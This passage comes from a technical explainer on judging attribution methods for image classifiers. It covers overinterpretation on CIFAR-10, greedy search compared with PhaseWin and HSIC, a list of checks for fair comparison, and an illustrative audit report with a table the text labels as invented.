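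*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) applied the procedure to three kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The networks were at least 99 per cent confident on subsets of pixels that covered, on average, less than 5 per cent of the image, or about 50 pixels. When the researchers kept only the best 5 per cent of pixels in every test image, accuracy stayed the same and average confidence rose by 0.012 to 0.035. People can't recognise anything in the remaining pixels. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class where people see no relevant content.

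One reading is that the search created the effect. It tests half a million altered images and follows those that a particular network happens to respond to strongly. Subsets selected with one ResNet18 support this reading. That network classified 94.8 per cent of them correctly, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, classified only 25.8 per cent correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With ResNet20, many of the selected pixels lay along the bottom edge because of how the search broke ties.

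The classifiers may instead have a real fault. The selected pixels are unaltered parts of real images, and new networks trained only on these pixel subsets classify the corresponding subsets of test images with little loss of accuracy. Carter and colleagues conclude that the dataset contains statistical patterns that a network can use without learning what the objects look like.

The retraining evidence has a gap, however, because the original network determined which pixels to keep in both the training and test images, and the positions of those pixels alone may reveal its prediction. Carter and colleagues found that random pixels were much less predictive, but random positions reveal nothing about the prediction, so this comparison doesn't rule out the problem. Training a network only on the positions, with every kept pixel painted white, would show how much they reveal.

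Both readings can be partly right. A network that assigns 99 per cent confidence to an image showing only fifty scattered dots has a fault, which matters if the network may receive damaged images. But those dots may have little influence on its answer for the complete image. Hiding only the dots tests this with one query. If the confidence barely falls, the dots were sufficient but not necessary. Carter and colleagues also found that combining several networks made the subsets more meaningful to people, which suggests that part of the effect is specific to individual networks.

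Average highest confidence is doubtful for the same reason, because it records only the highest response along an ordering. On the 2,000 photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified, greedy search reached an average of 0.7425 for the true class and 0.8932 for the wrong prediction. Some of these photographs may show both objects, in which case both peaks could reflect real evidence. But if a search can find strong support for two answers in the same photograph, a high peak doesn't explain why the classifier chose one of them. The control search for a third, unrelated class is useful here too.

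The three largest score gaps between greedy search and PhaseWin are another reason for caution. Gu and colleagues attribute them to noisy or background fragments that the classifier scored highly and PhaseWin selected later. If this is common, some of greedy search's higher score comes from fragments that a person would call meaningless.

Not every high peak comes from tiny fragments of the image. On misclassified birds, Chen and colleagues got a higher peak from separate patches than from HSIC groups, but only after more than a quarter of the photograph was visible. Up to that point, the patches reached 0.2020 and the groups 0.2430.

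### How to check a comparison

The following checks separate a lead that depends on the conditions of the search from one that survives outside them:

1. Score the orderings with a fill and a division that the search did not use. To transfer an ordering, give every pixel the rank of its old region, average the ranks inside each new region, and sort. The search then goes through the same kind of conversion as its rivals.
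2. Score random orderings of the same regions, and the reverse of each ordering under test. With one fill and the trapezoid rule, reversal must swap the insertion and deletion scores exactly, so a mismatch indicates an error in the code.
3. Add a measure that neither method maximises. For μ-fidelity, fix the subset size, the fill and the rule for converting orderings into values before looking at any results.
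4. Give every method the same number of queries, including those for prior maps and for tuning.
5. Report the spread over photographs as well as the average, including how often each method is ahead.
6. Repeat the comparison on synthetic images with known evidence.

A minority of images accounts for more of greedy search's average lead over PhaseWin on some classifiers than on others. On CLIP RN101, greedy search led by more than 10 points on 20.1 per cent of images, which supplied 62.9 per cent of its total advantage. On ResNet-101, it led by that much on 7.7 per cent of images, which supplied 39.4 per cent.

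The last check can use FunnyBirds, a dataset that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023. Its images show computer-generated birds made from five kinds of part (beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail), and the combination defines the class. The software can redraw the same scene without the beak, for example, so removing a part leaves ordinary background instead of a black patch. The training images include birds with missing parts, so such birds are not new to the classifier.

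This lets researchers rank the parts by how much the response falls when the software leaves each one out, and compare that ranking with an ordering found using a fill. The class definitions alone are not a sufficient standard, because a network may rely on only some of the parts that distinguish a class. Success on cartoon birds may also not carry over to photographs.

### A short example report

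Suppose an auditor wants to know whether greedy search is more faithful than HSIC for one classifier. The auditor tests 200 correctly classified photographs, with the predicted class as the target. Greedy search uses black fill and 40 superpixels, which takes 1,641 queries per photograph, and HSIC gets the same number. The first three rows of this invented table give the median of insertion minus deletion by the trapezoid rule, and the last gives median μ-fidelity:

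| Test | Greedy search | HSIC | Random ordering | Greedy search ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same superpixels, black fill | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 94% |
| Same superpixels, fill estimated from the surroundings | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 71% |
| 7 × 7 patches, estimated fill | 0.35 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 53% |
| μ-fidelity, 8 superpixels hidden, estimated fill | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 42% |

Both methods beat random orderings in every row, so both find regions that affect the classifier. Reversing each ordering swaps its two scores, as expected. Greedy search leads HSIC by 0.21 when scored with the same fill and image division it used in its search. The lead falls to 0.07 with the new fill, and to 0.01 when the division changes too. HSIC is slightly better on μ-fidelity. On 100 FunnyBirds images, with a network of the same design, greedy search ranks the most important part first in 81 cases and HSIC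 in 79.

The report should therefore say that greedy search finds much better orderings of these superpixels on a black background, but that there is no good evidence that it is more faithful to this classifier in general. With one random ordering per photograph and 200 subsets for μ-fidelity, the checks on photographs take about 900 queries each, a little over half as many as the search. An auditor who only needs to know which superpixels restore the prediction on a black background can rely on the first row.
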